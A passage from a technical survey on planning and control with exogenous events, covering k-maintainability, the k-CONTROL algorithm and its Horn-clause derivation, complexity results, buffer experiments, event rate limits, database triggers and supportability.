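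Their method has two weaknesses. Experts must supply the list of safe states, and the agent can wait forever in one of them, no nearer to its goal, when no robust plan leads out. Chrpa, Pilát and Med (2021), in *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*, address both. They prove that a state is safe if it is not a dead end and other events can undo every event that may occur afterwards, as when a ship sails back and forth or a vanished platform reappears. Their planner then chooses crossings that will eventually become possible. In one example, a ship patrols the middle column of a small grid. The agent can never cross safely in the middle row, because the ship is always there or one cell away, but it can cross safely in the bottom row whenever the ship is at the top.

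The vehicle in that example has to wait for the ship to reach the top, so the guarantee depends on a fairness assumption that every possible combination of events has a chance of occurring. A captain who wanted to stop the vehicle could keep the ship near the bottom forever, and the vehicle would survive but never cross.

Both methods also assume that the agent and events take turns, with at most one set of non-interfering events between consecutive actions. The five-step crossing depends on this, because the ship needs at least eight turns to move eight steps. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, drop the assumption because actions and events can take different lengths of time. They allow any finite sequence of events between two actions, which is close to the timing in the maintenance work. Crossing quickly is then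 no longer enough. A robust plan must avoid shipping lanes altogether, or cross them underwater if the vehicle can dive. More generally, every state along the way must be safe by the 2020 definition, because events could otherwise turn it into a dead end before the next action.

To check a given plan, Chrpa and Karpas use an ordinary planner to search for a sequence of events that would stop one of the plan's actions from being carried out or its goal from being reached. The plan is robust exactly when the planner can prove that no such sequence exists. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, so they also give a fast check that accepts only robust plans but rejects some robust ones.

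The fast check's wrong rejections matter when something limits the events. Suppose a ship has three units of fuel and uses one per move. It cannot reach the far end of its lane, so the vehicle can safely cross there. The fast check ignores fuel use and treats the whole lane as dangerous. Chrpa and Karpas, in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, a paper for the 2026 ICAPS conference, replace it with a method that determines exactly which facts events can change. On 12 problems with limited fuel or dogs on leashes, the earlier method reported that no robust plan existed for any, while the new one found plans for nine. The new method's faster version took up to about three minutes per problem, compared with less than a second for the earlier method. A limit on events supports a strict guarantee only if the state keeps track of it, as with the fuel here and the counter for the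 buffers.

These plans achieve a goal once, but they can also help maintain a condition. Chrpa and Karpas require the goal to hold at the end of the plan and after any further events, so the plan ends in states that pass the event-only test. If the starting states fail that test, the agent may still be able to reach states that pass it by following a robust plan whose goal is the condition. The condition would then hold without a break from that point on, though it might not hold on the way there.

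## Computing a control that restores the condition

A designer who settles for recovery needs a control and a matching recoverable set. Trying every control is impractical even for small systems. With two possible actions in each of 50 states, there are 2^50 controls, more than 10^15.

Baral and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called k-CONTROL. Its input is a system with its exogenous events, the sets S and E, and a number k. If a control that k-maintains S with respect to E exists, the algorithm returns one; otherwise it reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time.

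### Why the shortest route can fail

The six-state system from the section on specifications shows why the problem is difficult. The system starts in b, E contains only h, and k is 3. The agent can reach h through c and d or through f. In f, the event e may push the system into g, where the agent has no action. The agent goes from b to f by action a′ and makes all its other moves by action a.

Nakamura and colleagues based their 2000 algorithm on finding the shortest route to E from each state and taking its first step. In b the shortest route is a′ followed by a, so the algorithm sends the agent to f. That puts g in the closure, so the algorithm reports failure, although the control that takes the longer route 3-maintains h. The algorithm is sound, since any control it returns is correct, but this example shows that it is not complete.

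Baral and Eiter explain why this is hard to repair by searching more carefully. A search forward from the starting states has to choose among several actions that all seem to lead to E. A bad choice shows up only later, when an event leads to a state from which E can't be reached, and the search must then backtrack. A search backward from E has the same problem. One correction is enough in the six-state system, but in a large system the search may have to try very many combinations of choices.

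### Ruling out states by counting steps

k-CONTROL avoids this backtracking because it chooses no actions until it has worked out which states are beyond recovery. It keeps a counter for each state, written here as count(s), and another for each agent action that is possible in a state outside E, written count(s, a). A count of i means that the agent needs at least i + 1 undisturbed steps to reach E, as far as the algorithm has established. Counts can only rise, and a count of k means that the algorithm has ruled the state or action out.

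States in E start with a count of −1. States outside E start with 0, except that those without any agent action start with k. All actions start with 0. The algorithm then applies three rules until no count changes:

- **Events.** If an event can lead from s to a state whose count is k, count(s) rises to k.
- **Actions.** count(s, a) rises to one more than the highest count among the possible outcomes of a, but never above k.
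- **States.** Outside E, count(s) rises to the lowest count among the agent's actions in s.

There is no control if the count of a starting state outside E reaches k, or if the count of a starting state in E rises above −1. Otherwise, the algorithm gives each state outside E with a count below k an action with the lowest count in that state. The table shows the run for the six-state system with k = 3.

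| | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| count(h) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| count(g) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| count(f) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| count(d) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| count(c) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| count(b, a) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| count(b, a′) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| count(b) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The dead end g starts with a count of 3. On the first pass, the event rule raises f to 3 as well, although h is only one action away from f. Since a′ leads from b to f, the count of a′ in b also rises to 3. The count of a in b rises to 1 and then, once c has reached 1, to 2. A third pass changes nothing. Action a now has the lowest count in b, so the algorithm chooses the longer route, with action a in b, c and d and no action in f or g. The states with counts below 3, namely b, c, d and h, form the recoverable set of this control. With k = 2, both actions in b reach the limit and the algorithm reports that there is no control,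 because the safe route takes three steps.

The event rule changes counts only when an event can lead to a state with a count of k, which the algorithm has already ruled out. If k is at least 6, for example, an event that takes the system from a state two steps from E to one five steps away changes no counts, because the agent gets a new window of k steps after every event.

Implementers should use the 2008 version of the algorithm. The listing that Baral and Eiter published in 2004 does not raise an action's count when one of its outcomes already has a count of k. On the six-state system, the count of a′ in b would therefore stay low, and the procedure would wrongly send the agent to f. The logical clauses from which they derived the listing, in the same paper, do not have this error.

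The action rule uses the worst outcome, so the algorithm also handles actions with uncertain results. Suppose that a in c may lead to f as well as to d. Then a in c gets the count of f, the counts of both actions in b reach 3, and no control exists for any k. Now suppose the agent also gets an action in g that leads to f or h. Then no state reaches the limit, count(b, a′) settles at 1 and count(b, a) at 2, and the algorithm chooses the shorter route, a′. Baral and colleagues say that the choice in b is a and the alternative is a′, but they seem to have swapped the two, because both their rule and the solver output they print select a′.

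### From a logical formula to counters

Baral and Eiter used logic to develop k-CONTROL. They first wrote the problem as an instance of propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a given formula true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT in general, although solvers can handle many large formulas.

For each state s and each i from 0 to k, the formula has a variable can(s, i), which stands for "the agent can get from s to E in at most i steps of its own". If every action has one certain outcome, the formula consists of these conditions:

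- can(s, i) implies can(s, i + 1).
- can(s, 0) is false for every state outside E.
- For s outside E and i at least 1, can(s, i) implies can(s′, i − 1) for at least one state s′ that an agent action can reach from s.
- If an event can lead from s to s′, can(s, k) implies can(s′, k).
- can(s, k) is true for every starting state outside E, and can(s, 0) for every starting state in E.

If values exist that satisfy all the conditions, we can read a control from them. In each state outside E for which can(s, k) is true, the agent takes an action that leads to a state closer to E. In the six-state system, can(b, 3) must be true, which requires can(c, 2) or can(f, 2). If can(f, 2) were true, can(f, 3) would be true, and so would can(g, 3) because of the event e. But can(g, 3) is false because the agent has no action in g. So can(c, 2) must be true, and the agent has to go through c.

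Conditions with an "or" in their conclusion make satisfiability hard, because a solver may have to guess which alternative to make true. In this formula, however, no condition has more than one premise, so replacing can(s, i) with its opposite, cannot(s, i), reverses each implication and turns the alternatives into joint premises. For example, cannot(c, 2) and cannot(f, 2) together imply cannot(b, 3). Clauses with any number of premises and at most one conclusion are called Horn clauses, and a solver can handle them without guessing. It starts from the statements that hold without any premise and adds each conclusion once all its premises are true. The result is the least model, the smallest set of true statements that satisfies the clauses. William Dowling and Jean Gallier showed in 1984 how to compute it in time proportional to the size of the formula.

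The six-state system has 24 variables, and 14 of the "cannot" statements are true in its least model. The counters record the same facts. For example, a count of 2 for b stands for cannot(b, 0), cannot(b, 1) and cannot(b, 2). k-CONTROL computes the least model but stores one number per state instead of a list of statements. For actions with uncertain outcomes, Baral and Eiter add variables for each pair of a state and an action, and the clauses are still Horn.

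Formulating the problem in logic first provided a proof that k-CONTROL is correct, because the algorithm follows the clauses step by step. It also provided a polynomial bound from existing results, and programs that could be run before the final algorithm was written.

### Large and small controls

The least model contains the fewest possible "cannot" statements, so it leaves as many states recoverable as possible. The control it produces is maximal, meaning that if any control that k-maintains the starting states has rules for a state outside E, this one does too. It also shows which other states could be added to S without losing the guarantee. In the six-state system with k = 3, the system could also start in c, d or h, but not in f or g.

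A designer may prefer a control with fewer rules, for example because the agent has little memory. To find one, Baral and colleagues start from the least model and declare states unrecoverable one at a time, keeping each declaration that does not lead to a contradiction. In the variant where the agent can escape from g, the maximal control has rules for b, c, d, f and g. A small control needs rules only for b, f and g, because an agent that goes through f never visits c or d.

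The result is minimal only in the sense that no further state can be dropped. Without the event e, for instance, both routes in the six-state system are safe. If we drop c first, rules for b and f remain, but if we drop f first, we need rules for b, c and d. Both procedures take polynomial time. A small control also protects less against mistakes in the model. If an unforeseen event takes the system to c, the agent with the maximal control still has a rule to follow, while the agent with rules only for b and f does nothing.

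The algorithm often leaves a choice between equally good actions. For the buffers of capacity 3, with the goal of an empty buffer 1 and k = 6, no state reaches the limit, so insertions do not affect the counts. In three states, (2, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 2), moving an object and processing one are equally good. This gives eight controls, all of which need six steps from (3, 3). K_b moves an object in all three states, and a control that Baral and colleagues obtained from a solver processes one in all three.

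None of the eight has an action when buffer 1 is empty, whereas K_b keeps processing there. A designer can add such actions to any control the algorithm produces, as long as they lead only to states with counts below k.

### When no k is given

Sometimes a designer wants to know only whether some k works. The number of states is always large enough, because an undisturbed recovery need never repeat a state. The designer could therefore run k-CONTROL with k equal to the number of states. Following a suggestion from the reviewers of their article, Baral and colleagues looked for a faster method that runs in two phases:

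1. Start with the states in E. Add any state in which the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set so far, and repeat until nothing new appears. The set then contains every state from which the agent could reach E if no events occurred.
2. Remove any state from which an event can lead out of the set, and any state outside E in which each of the agent's actions may lead out of it. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

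If a starting state is missing at the end, the algorithm reports that no k works. Otherwise it builds the control backwards from E. In the six-state system, the first phase collects every state except g. The second removes f, because e leads from f to g, but keeps b, because a still leads from b to c. The algorithm then builds the control from h back to d, c and b.

The article's listing does not state explicitly two details that an implementation needs. First, only actions that are possible in a state may count. Otherwise, the first phase could add g to the set because of an action that is impossible in g. Second, as described above, the second phase's rule about actions must not apply to the states in E. Otherwise, it would remove h because the agent has no action there.

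A more serious problem is that the second phase can keep too many states. Suppose the six-state system has no route through c, and the agent has an action in b that leaves the system in b. The first phase again collects b and f, and the second removes f. But b stays, because that action leads back to b, which is still in the set. The algorithm then returns a control with no action in b, although the agent has no safe way to reach h. Baral and colleagues omit the proof that the procedure is correct, and warn about cycles only when they describe how to build the control.

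We can repair the procedure by repeating the two phases in turn on the remaining states until neither changes the set. In this example, the repeated first phase starts from h and cannot add b, so no control exists. Each round removes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. The linear running time that Baral and colleagues claim for the two phases does not apply to the repaired version, whose worst case is no better than that of k-CONTROL with k set to the number of states.

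### What the computation costs

k-CONTROL runs in time at most proportional to k times the size of the input, which lists every state and transition. This is because each state's counter can rise at most k + 1 times, and after each rise the algorithm needs to recheck only the transitions into that state. If k is bounded by a constant, the running time is linear in the size of the input.

Methods that accept a wider range of goals need more computation. Baral and colleagues, with Kabanza's help, examined the planning method of Barbeau, Kabanza and St-Denis and found that for k-maintainability it may attach as many as 2^k formulas to a state, though a modification would reduce this to about k. A method that Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published in 2006 handles a large class of goals made from "always eventually" conditions in time cubic in the number of states.

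Deciding whether a control exists is P-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that using many processors cannot drastically speed up such problems. The problem remains P-complete even if k is 1, every action has only one possible outcome, and there is only one exogenous event.

The proof shows how a single event can make one-step recovery difficult. Baral and colleagues translate the question of whether a statement follows from logical rules into a maintenance problem. Suppose the rules are "p if q and r", "q" and "r", and the question is whether p follows. The system starts in a state that stands for "prove p". The agent chooses a rule that concludes p, which takes the system into E. The event then moves the system to a state where the agent has to choose a rule for q. Before the agent acts, the event may occur again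 and move the system to a state where the agent has to choose a rule for r instead. A control that always recovers in one step must handle both states, so it amounts to a complete proof of p. Each state also includes a number that decreases with each round, which prevents the agent from succeeding with a circular argument.

The event in effect cuts a long task into one-step pieces, so a small k does not make the problem easier. Without events, the difficulty depends on k and on whether the agent's actions are deterministic.

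| | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Events, even with k = 1 and certain outcomes | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| No events, uncertain outcomes, k unlimited or part of the input | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| No events, certain outcomes, k unlimited or part of the input | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No events, k fixed in advance | logarithmic time hierarchy | co-NP-complete |

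The NL-complete case amounts to checking whether a graph has a path from one point to another. In the bottom row, k does not grow with the system. To test k = 1, for example, we check whether each starting state is in E or has an action whose outcomes all lie in E. Tests like this take constant time if the number of processors can grow polynomially with the size of the system. With events, we must also check the states that events lead to, because the system may leave E again and end up in a state that needs its own way back.

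The right-hand column applies when a designer describes a state by the values of several variables. Such a description can be exponentially shorter than a list of states. For example, ten numbers are enough to describe a state of ten buffers that each have capacity 3, but there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible states. EXP-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, so no efficient translation can turn every such maintenance problem into a SAT instance of reasonable size, although this is possible if there are no events and k is fixed. Some large systems have enough structure for faster methods, and abstraction, which merges many states into one, can also reduce the work.

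### Experiments with larger buffers

Baral and colleagues compared their methods on the buffers, with capacities of 10, 20 and 30. The goal was stricter than in the main example, since both buffers had to be empty. The system started in (1, 1) or in (3, 5), and k ranged from 5 to 70. They measured how long each method took to decide whether a control exists. Their computer had a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4 processor and 512 MB of memory. They tested four approaches:

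- **SAT.** A Java program wrote out the SAT formula, and the solver zChaff looked for a solution.
- **Horn.** A Java program wrote out the Horn clauses, and an answer set solver computed a model. Answer set solvers find models of logical rules that may also contain "not". The two they used were DLV and Smodels, the latter with its preprocessor Lparse.
- **Direct.** They implemented k-CONTROL itself in Java.
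- **Rules with variables.** They gave the answer set solvers a short program that works for any system, plus a description of the buffers, and let the solvers expand it.

The table gives total times in seconds. The times in the Horn column and the last column are for DLV, and the program in the last column is the version that allows uncertain outcomes.

| Capacity, k, start | Control exists | SAT | Horn | Direct | Rules with variables |
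|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 21, (1, 1) | yes | 7.6 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 20, 45, (1, 1) | yes | 854.1 | 12.1 | 162.1 | 15.0 |
| 30, 45, (3, 5) | no | 4,274.5 | 26.9 | 940.4 | 19.3 |
| 30, 50, (3, 5) | no | out of memory | 40.6 | 1,065.4 | 21.9 |
| 30, 65, (3, 5) | yes | out of memory | out of memory | 1,319.1 | 53.5 |

At capacity 30, the SAT approach ran out of memory from k = 50 and the Horn approach from k = 55, although this system has only 961 states. Both use separate statements for each number of steps up to k, so the formulas grow with k as well as with the size of the system. The direct algorithm and the rules with variables finished every case up to k = 70.

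The slow SAT times come almost entirely from writing the formula. In the case with capacity 20, writing it took 852.1 of the 854.1 seconds, and zChaff solved it in the remaining two. The Java program wrote the corresponding Horn clauses in under four seconds, and DLV solved them in 8.4. Baral and colleagues suspect that the delay came from how their program converted names to numbers for zChaff. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether SAT solvers or answer set solvers suit the problem better.

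The direct algorithm was also slower than its theoretical bound suggests. Its time grew with k about as expected, from 23 seconds at k = 5 to 162 seconds at k = 45 for capacity 20. But its time also grew roughly with the square of the number of states. At k = 20, it took about 6 seconds for 121 states, about 80 for 441 and 444 for 961. The number of transitions in this system grows only about as fast as the number of states, so a careful implementation should be much faster. Baral and colleagues attribute the slowness to the Java data structures they used.

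They found the same pattern without a fixed k, in tests up to capacity 100 (10,201 states). With both buffers empty as the goal, DLV took 24 seconds on the largest case and Smodels took 42, both using rules with variables. Their Java version of the two-phase algorithm took 9,762 seconds at capacity 70 and exceeded the 10,000-second limit at larger capacities. These tests could not expose the flaw in the second phase, because that phase had nothing to remove. The agent can reach each tested goal from any state with at least as many objects as the goal, and insertions only add objects, so they never lead out of the set from the first phase.

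Baral and colleagues' logic program decides whether a control exists. When they added rules that also output the control, the solvers slowed down for large k, because the number of copies that one of the rules expands into grows with the square of k. They avoided this by giving those rules to the solver in a separate second run, which took a few seconds at most.

### The same method for other planning problems

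*Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning* (Baral, Eiter and Zhao, 2005) applies the method to three kinds of plan for actions with uncertain outcomes. Alessandro Cimatti and others had defined these plans for systems without separate exogenous events. A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes are favorable, and a strong plan reaches it whatever the outcomes are. A strong cyclic plan may revisit states, but the goal remains reachable from every state along the way.

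Their example has four states, b, c, d and e, with e as the goal. Action x leads from b to c, and from c either back to b or on to e. Action y leads from b or c to the dead end d. No strong plan exists, because x may return the agent to b every time. The plan that uses x in both b and c is strong cyclic, since the agent always has another chance to reach e.

For strong cyclic plans, the SAT formula requires that at least one outcome of the chosen action lead closer to the goal, and that the goal still be reachable from all the others. The clauses again become Horn when reversed, which gives a polynomial algorithm with counters like those in k-CONTROL. Strong and weak plans need only simpler sets of Horn clauses, and a strong plan can be found in linear time. As with maintenance, the least model gives a plan for as many states as possible, which a designer can reduce to a smaller plan. Baral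 and colleagues show how to attach costs to actions in DLV so that the solver returns a preferred plan when several exist.

When k is unlimited, maintenance problems without exogenous events are the same as strong planning problems. Problems with events can be translated to strong cyclic planning if each state also records how many actions the agent has taken since the last event. This multiplies the number of states by k, and in 2008 Baral and colleagues did not know whether a translation could avoid this increase.

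## Choosing k and limiting how often events may occur

The smallest k that a control can guarantee is the largest number of undisturbed steps it needs to reach E from a state in the closure. The smallest k for the system is the lowest value that any control achieves.

Baral and colleagues note that a control's guarantee still holds if E gets larger or if the system starts in other states of the same closure. A weaker goal or fewer starting states therefore never raises the smallest k. A different control may raise or lower the smallest k, because the control determines both the counts and the closure.

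### Emptying buffer 1

With capacity 3, K_b takes six steps from its worst state, (3, 3), which is the fewest possible. Baral and colleagues describe another six-step route, in which the agent processes all three objects in buffer 2 and then moves the other three into it.

The cautious control from the first section keeps the system out of (3, 3) by moving an object only when buffer 2 is empty, but it does no better in the worst case. From its worst state, (3, 1), it also needs six steps, alternating between processing and moving.

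No control can guarantee fewer than six steps. For any given control, let c be the largest number of objects buffer 2 ever holds. While buffer 2 holds c objects, insertions can fill buffer 1, so (3, c) is in the closure. From there the agent has to move three objects across and process at least three, or buffer 2 would end up with more than c. By the same argument, the smallest k for buffers of capacity n is 2n.

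Two controls with the same k can perform differently. From (3, 0), K_b empties buffer 1 in three steps, while the cautious control takes five. If the system may also start with both buffers full, K_b still needs at most six steps, but the cautious control needs eight.

### Emptying both buffers

If both buffers must be empty, E contains only (0, 0). Recovery from (i, j) then takes at least 2i + j steps, which is the measure of outstanding work from the section on strict conditions. From (3, 3), that is at least nine steps. Baral and colleagues give k = 9 for a system that may start in any state.

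If the system starts with both buffers empty, k = 7 is enough. The cautious control achieves this because it never lets buffer 2 hold more than one object, and the worst state is (3, 1). No control achieves a smaller k, because insertions can take the system to (3, 0), where the agent has to move an object, and one more insertion then leads to (3, 1). K_b lets the system reach (3, 3), so it needs nine steps even from (0, 0).

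The algorithm k-CONTROL looks for a control for a given k, so a designer who wants the smallest k has to run it several times. With k = 9, it treats moving and processing as equally good wherever both are possible, and it may return K_b. With k = 7, it rules out every state with more than one object in buffer 2 and returns the cautious control. A control that works for one k also works for every larger k, so each run can halve the remaining range. The buffers have 15 states outside E for this goal, so four runs are enough.

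### An error in the published value

With larger buffers of capacity max, the smallest k is 2·max + 1 from (1, 1), by the argument above, but 2·max + 5 from (3, 5). From (3, 5), insertions can fill buffer 1 before the agent acts, and recovery from (max, 5) takes 2·max + 5 steps. A control that always empties buffer 2 before moving the next object achieves this value. Baral and colleagues report 2·max + 1 for both starting states in their experiments, which is too small for (3, 5).

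The published results are consistent with both formulas because the experiments tested k in steps of five (apart from k = 21 at capacity 10, tested only for the start (1, 1)). For the start (3, 5) and capacity 20, the experiments found no control at k = 40 and found one at k = 45. The article's formula gives 41 and the corrected one gives 45. At capacity 30, the change came between 60 and 65, and the formulas give 61 and 65. A run with k = 44 at capacity 20 would have shown which formula was right. The error in the article's formula does not affect the running times or the answers in the published table.

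### From k to a limit on events

A guarantee that depends on k undisturbed steps is useful only if the agent gets those steps. Nakamura and colleagues point out that designers of software systems can often arrange this because they control how requests enter. If each step takes at most t units of time, an undisturbed recovery takes at most k·t, so the system can admit 1/(k·t) exogenous events per unit of time.

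Suppose each step in the buffer system takes at most half a second. With k = 6, a recovery takes at most three seconds, so the system can accept one insertion every three seconds, or 20 per minute. Buffer 1 is then empty at some point between any two insertions. The insertion cycle that made K_b fail earlier can't occur, and "always eventually f" holds as long as insertions stay within this limit.

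The limit has to be a minimum gap between events. An average of 20 insertions per minute would let all 20 arrive in quick succession and keep buffer 1 occupied until the burst ended. If there are several kinds of exogenous event, the gap has to apply to all of them together. The time t also has to include how long the agent takes to notice the new state and choose its action.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest starting from the event rate. If the system has to accept m events per unit of time, k can be at most 1/(m·t), and the designer looks for a control that achieves this k. For example, 30 insertions per minute leave two seconds, or four steps, between insertions. No control can guarantee an empty buffer 1 within four steps. The designer could shorten each step to at most a third of a second or accept a weaker goal. Allowing one object in buffer 1 lowers the smallest k to 4, because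 the agent has to remove only two objects from a full buffer.

The table shows the limits for four goals, with steps of half a second and both buffers empty at the start.

| Goal | Smallest k | Gap between insertions | Insertions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two objects in buffer 1 | 2 | 1 second | 60 |
| At most one object in buffer 1 | 4 | 2 seconds | 30 |
| Buffer 1 empty | 6 | 3 seconds | 20 |
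| Both buffers empty | 7 | 3.5 seconds | 17 |

Limiting admissions does not reduce demand. If 30 objects arrive per minute and the system admits 20, the queue outside grows by 10 every minute, and the guarantee about buffer 1 does not cover that queue.

### How conservative the limit is

The limit allows time for a recovery from the worst state, but a system that starts in E never reaches that state if insertions stay within the limit. Each recovery leaves buffer 1 empty. The next insertion puts one object in it, and K_b moves that object to buffer 2 in one step, or in two if buffer 2 is full. Recovering from one insertion therefore takes at most two steps, or one second in the example, so K_b can handle 60 insertions per minute, three times the limit of 20. No control can handle more than 60 per minute indefinitely, since each object needs two steps.

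The slower rate lets the system recover if the limit fails. After a burst that fills both buffers, K_b empties buffer 1 before the next insertion if insertions come every six steps. If they come every two steps, K_b processes one object and moves one, and the next insertion fills buffer 1 again, so the system returns to (3, 3) each time. A designer who chooses the faster rate has to be sure that the limit never fails, or close the entrance after a burst until the agent has caught up.

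The faster rate also needs its own calculation. We can add the limit to the model, using the counter from the section on strict conditions, and compute k again. With two steps between insertions and empty buffers at the start, K_b always empties buffer 1 in one step, so k falls to 1. This value is valid only for that gap and doesn't imply that a gap of one step is enough. With only one action per insertion, buffer 1 eventually fills up under any control, as the section on strict conditions showed.

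Using one t for all steps also makes the limit stricter than necessary. If processing takes half a second and a move takes a tenth, k·t is still three seconds, but K_b's recovery from (3, 3) takes only 1.8 seconds for its three moves and three processing steps.

### Triggers in a company database

Nakamura and colleagues' main example of a system whose designers can limit events is the company database from the first section. E contains the states that meet the database's two requirements, that every employee's department exists and that every department's manager belongs to that department. The exogenous events are users deleting employees. The agent is the trigger, which responds when a manager is deleted by deleting the department and then everyone else in it.

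Suppose Ruiz manages Sales, where Okafor and Lind also work, and a user deletes Ruiz.

| Change | Sales in department table | Sales employees | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | yes | Ruiz, Okafor, Lind | none |
| User deletes Ruiz | yes | Okafor, Lind | Sales has no valid manager |
| Trigger deletes Sales | no | Okafor, Lind | two employees without a department |
| Trigger deletes Okafor | no | Lind | one employee without a department |
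| Trigger deletes Lind | no | none | none |

The trigger's first step restores one requirement but breaks the other, so the tables remain inconsistent until the last step. Deleting Okafor and Lind sets off the trigger again, but neither managed a department, so it does nothing more.

If each deleted row counts as a step, the trigger needs as many steps as the department had members, including the manager. But k also has to cover the case where users delete every manager before the trigger acts, and the trigger then has to empty both tables. In a company with 1,000 employees in 40 departments, this takes 1,000 steps to delete the remaining 960 employees and the 40 departments. At one millisecond per step, users can make only one deletion per second. If the largest department has 50 members, though, repairing a single deletion takes at most 50 milliseconds, which would allow 20 per second.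 As with the buffers, k is much larger than the number of steps needed to repair the effects of one event after a recovery.

The trigger handles only deletions of employees, the only kind of exogenous event that Nakamura and colleagues consider. *Deriving Production Rules for Constraint Maintenance* (Ceri and Widom, 1990) gives a method for listing all the operations that might violate a requirement, based on how the requirement is written in a database query language. For these two tables, the method lists eight kinds of operation: inserting or deleting rows in either table, and changing an employee's number, an employee's department, a department's number or its manager. If a user adds an employee to a department that does not exist, the trigger has no action to repair the error. If such insertions are possible, the trigger therefore does not maintain consistency for any k.

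### Making other updates wait

A database can hold back other updates until its triggers have finished, so it does not need to calculate the rate limit 1/(k·t). The triggers get as many undisturbed steps as they need, even if nobody knows k or t. This also avoids the delay that a fixed gap imposes on every event, because a deletion that needs no repair delays the next update only briefly.

In the system Ceri and Widom describe, a user's changes form a transaction, a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The triggers, which they call production rules, run when the user asks to commit the transaction (make it final). The rules' changes may trigger further rules, and the system commits only when no rules are left to run.

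This only works if the rules eventually stop. Ceri and Widom prove that they do, and that all requirements then hold, if each rule restores its own requirement whenever it acts and no cycle of rules that trigger each other runs forever. To help users check the second condition, their method graphs which rules can trigger which others and reports every cycle. In their case study of electricity network design, the analysis found two cycles that could have run forever, which they had not noticed when they wrote the rules. Their theorem doesn't bound the number of steps, so it can't supply the k for a rate limit, but a database that makes updates wait doesn't need that bound.

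Programmers have the same responsibility in current systems. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a trigger runs in the same transaction as the operation that set it off, according to the manual's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*. Triggers can set off other triggers with no direct limit on the number of levels, and the programmer has to prevent infinite recursion. If a trigger causes an error, the database undoes both the trigger's changes and the user's operation. This restores a consistent state but refuses the user's change.

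By default, PostgreSQL makes a transaction wait if it tries to change a row that another unfinished transaction has already changed, but updates to other rows can continue. In the example, another user can therefore add an employee to Sales while the trigger is deleting it, because the new row does not conflict with any row that the trigger has changed. Unless the database also locks the department row to which the new employee refers, both transactions can commit, and the new employee then belongs to a department that no longer exists.

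By default, a PostgreSQL query can't read other transactions' uncommitted changes. A user who queries the tables during the repair therefore sees them as they were before Ruiz's deletion, and a user who queries them after the commit sees them without Sales. If no other transaction interferes, the two requirements are violated only inside the transaction making the repair and always hold for everyone else.

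## When disturbances do not pause

Limiting the rate of events, or making updates wait, is possible only if someone controls when events happen. Nobody has that control when people keep using the cleaner's room or an adversary keeps putting obstacles in front of the robot. The agent may then never get k undisturbed steps in a row, in which case k-maintainability guarantees nothing, even if only one event interrupts each recovery.

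### Allowing some events during a recovery

Nakamura and colleagues proposed a more general notion, supportability, which allows a limited number of events during recovery. A set S is (k, l)-supportable with respect to E if, under some control, every run from every state in the closure reaches E within k transitions whenever at most l of those k transitions are exogenous events.

In the buffers, K_b needs six transitions to empty buffer 1 from (3, 3) if nothing arrives. With one insertion, it may need nine:

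(3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3)\*, (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2), (1, 3), (1, 2), (0, 3)

The extra object adds three transitions: the insertion, the move to buffer 2 and the processing step that makes room there. Each further insertion adds three more, so under K_b the empty buffer is (6 + 3l, l)-supportable. No control does better, because the argument that gave six as the smallest k still applies, with l more objects to insert, move and process.

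For a control that maintains E, we can compute the smallest k for each l. Let T(s, l) be the longest time the system can take to reach E from s with at most l events. If s is in E, T(s, l) is 0. Otherwise, it is one more than the largest value among T(s′, l) for the outcomes s′ of the agent's action and, if l is at least 1, T(s′, l − 1) for the outcomes s′ of events. The smallest k is the largest T(s, l) over all states s in the closure.

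The buffer agent can therefore cope with steady interference as long as insertions make up less than a third of all transitions. For example, if no four consecutive transitions include more than one insertion, then any 24 consecutive transitions include at most six. Since 6 + 3 × 6 = 24, buffer 1 is empty at some point during them. The agent may never get more than three undisturbed steps in a row, so its 6-maintainability alone would guarantee nothing. In the insertion cycle, exactly a third of the transitions are insertions. A window of 6 + 3l transitions then always includes l + 2 insertions, but the guarantee allows at most l.

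Nakamura and colleagues present k-maintainability and stabilizability as the two extremes of this scale. With l = 0, the agent has to recover only if no event occurs, which they equate with k-maintainability. With l = k, there is no limit on events. They state that S is stabilizable exactly when the same control makes it both alive and (m, m)-supportable for some m. For example, the goal of having at most two objects in buffer 1 is stabilizable, and it is (2, 2)-supportable.

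The two claims conflict if the control has no action in some state outside E. For example, the goal that buffer 1 not be empty is stabilizable but not maintainable for any k. Under K_b, the buffer holds an object again within four transitions (at most three processing steps, then an insertion), so the goal is (4, 4)-supportable. Under a literal reading of the definition, it is also (4, 0)-supportable, because no run that starts with buffer 1 empty has four transitions without an insertion. The equivalence at l = 0 holds if the control has an action in every state of the closure outside E. The same condition corrects their claim that stabilizability implies maintainability.

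### Counting the disturbances that defeat an agent

Supportability concerns how long recovery takes after a fixed number of events. We can also ask how many events it takes to defeat the agent. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, answer this for games in which a system and its environment move a token through a graph. A disturbance may override any of the system's moves and send the token somewhere else. The environment does not choose when this happens, and the model includes no assumption about how often it does. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada had introduced these games and solved them for safety goals, where the system only has to avoid certain states.

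A strategy is α-resilient if the system wins every play with fewer than α disturbances. A 1-resilient strategy therefore wins if no disturbances occur, and a 3-resilient strategy withstands any two. An ω-resilient strategy withstands any finite number of disturbances, and an (ω + 1)-resilient strategy withstands infinitely many. The resilience of a state is the highest α for which some strategy is α-resilient from that state.

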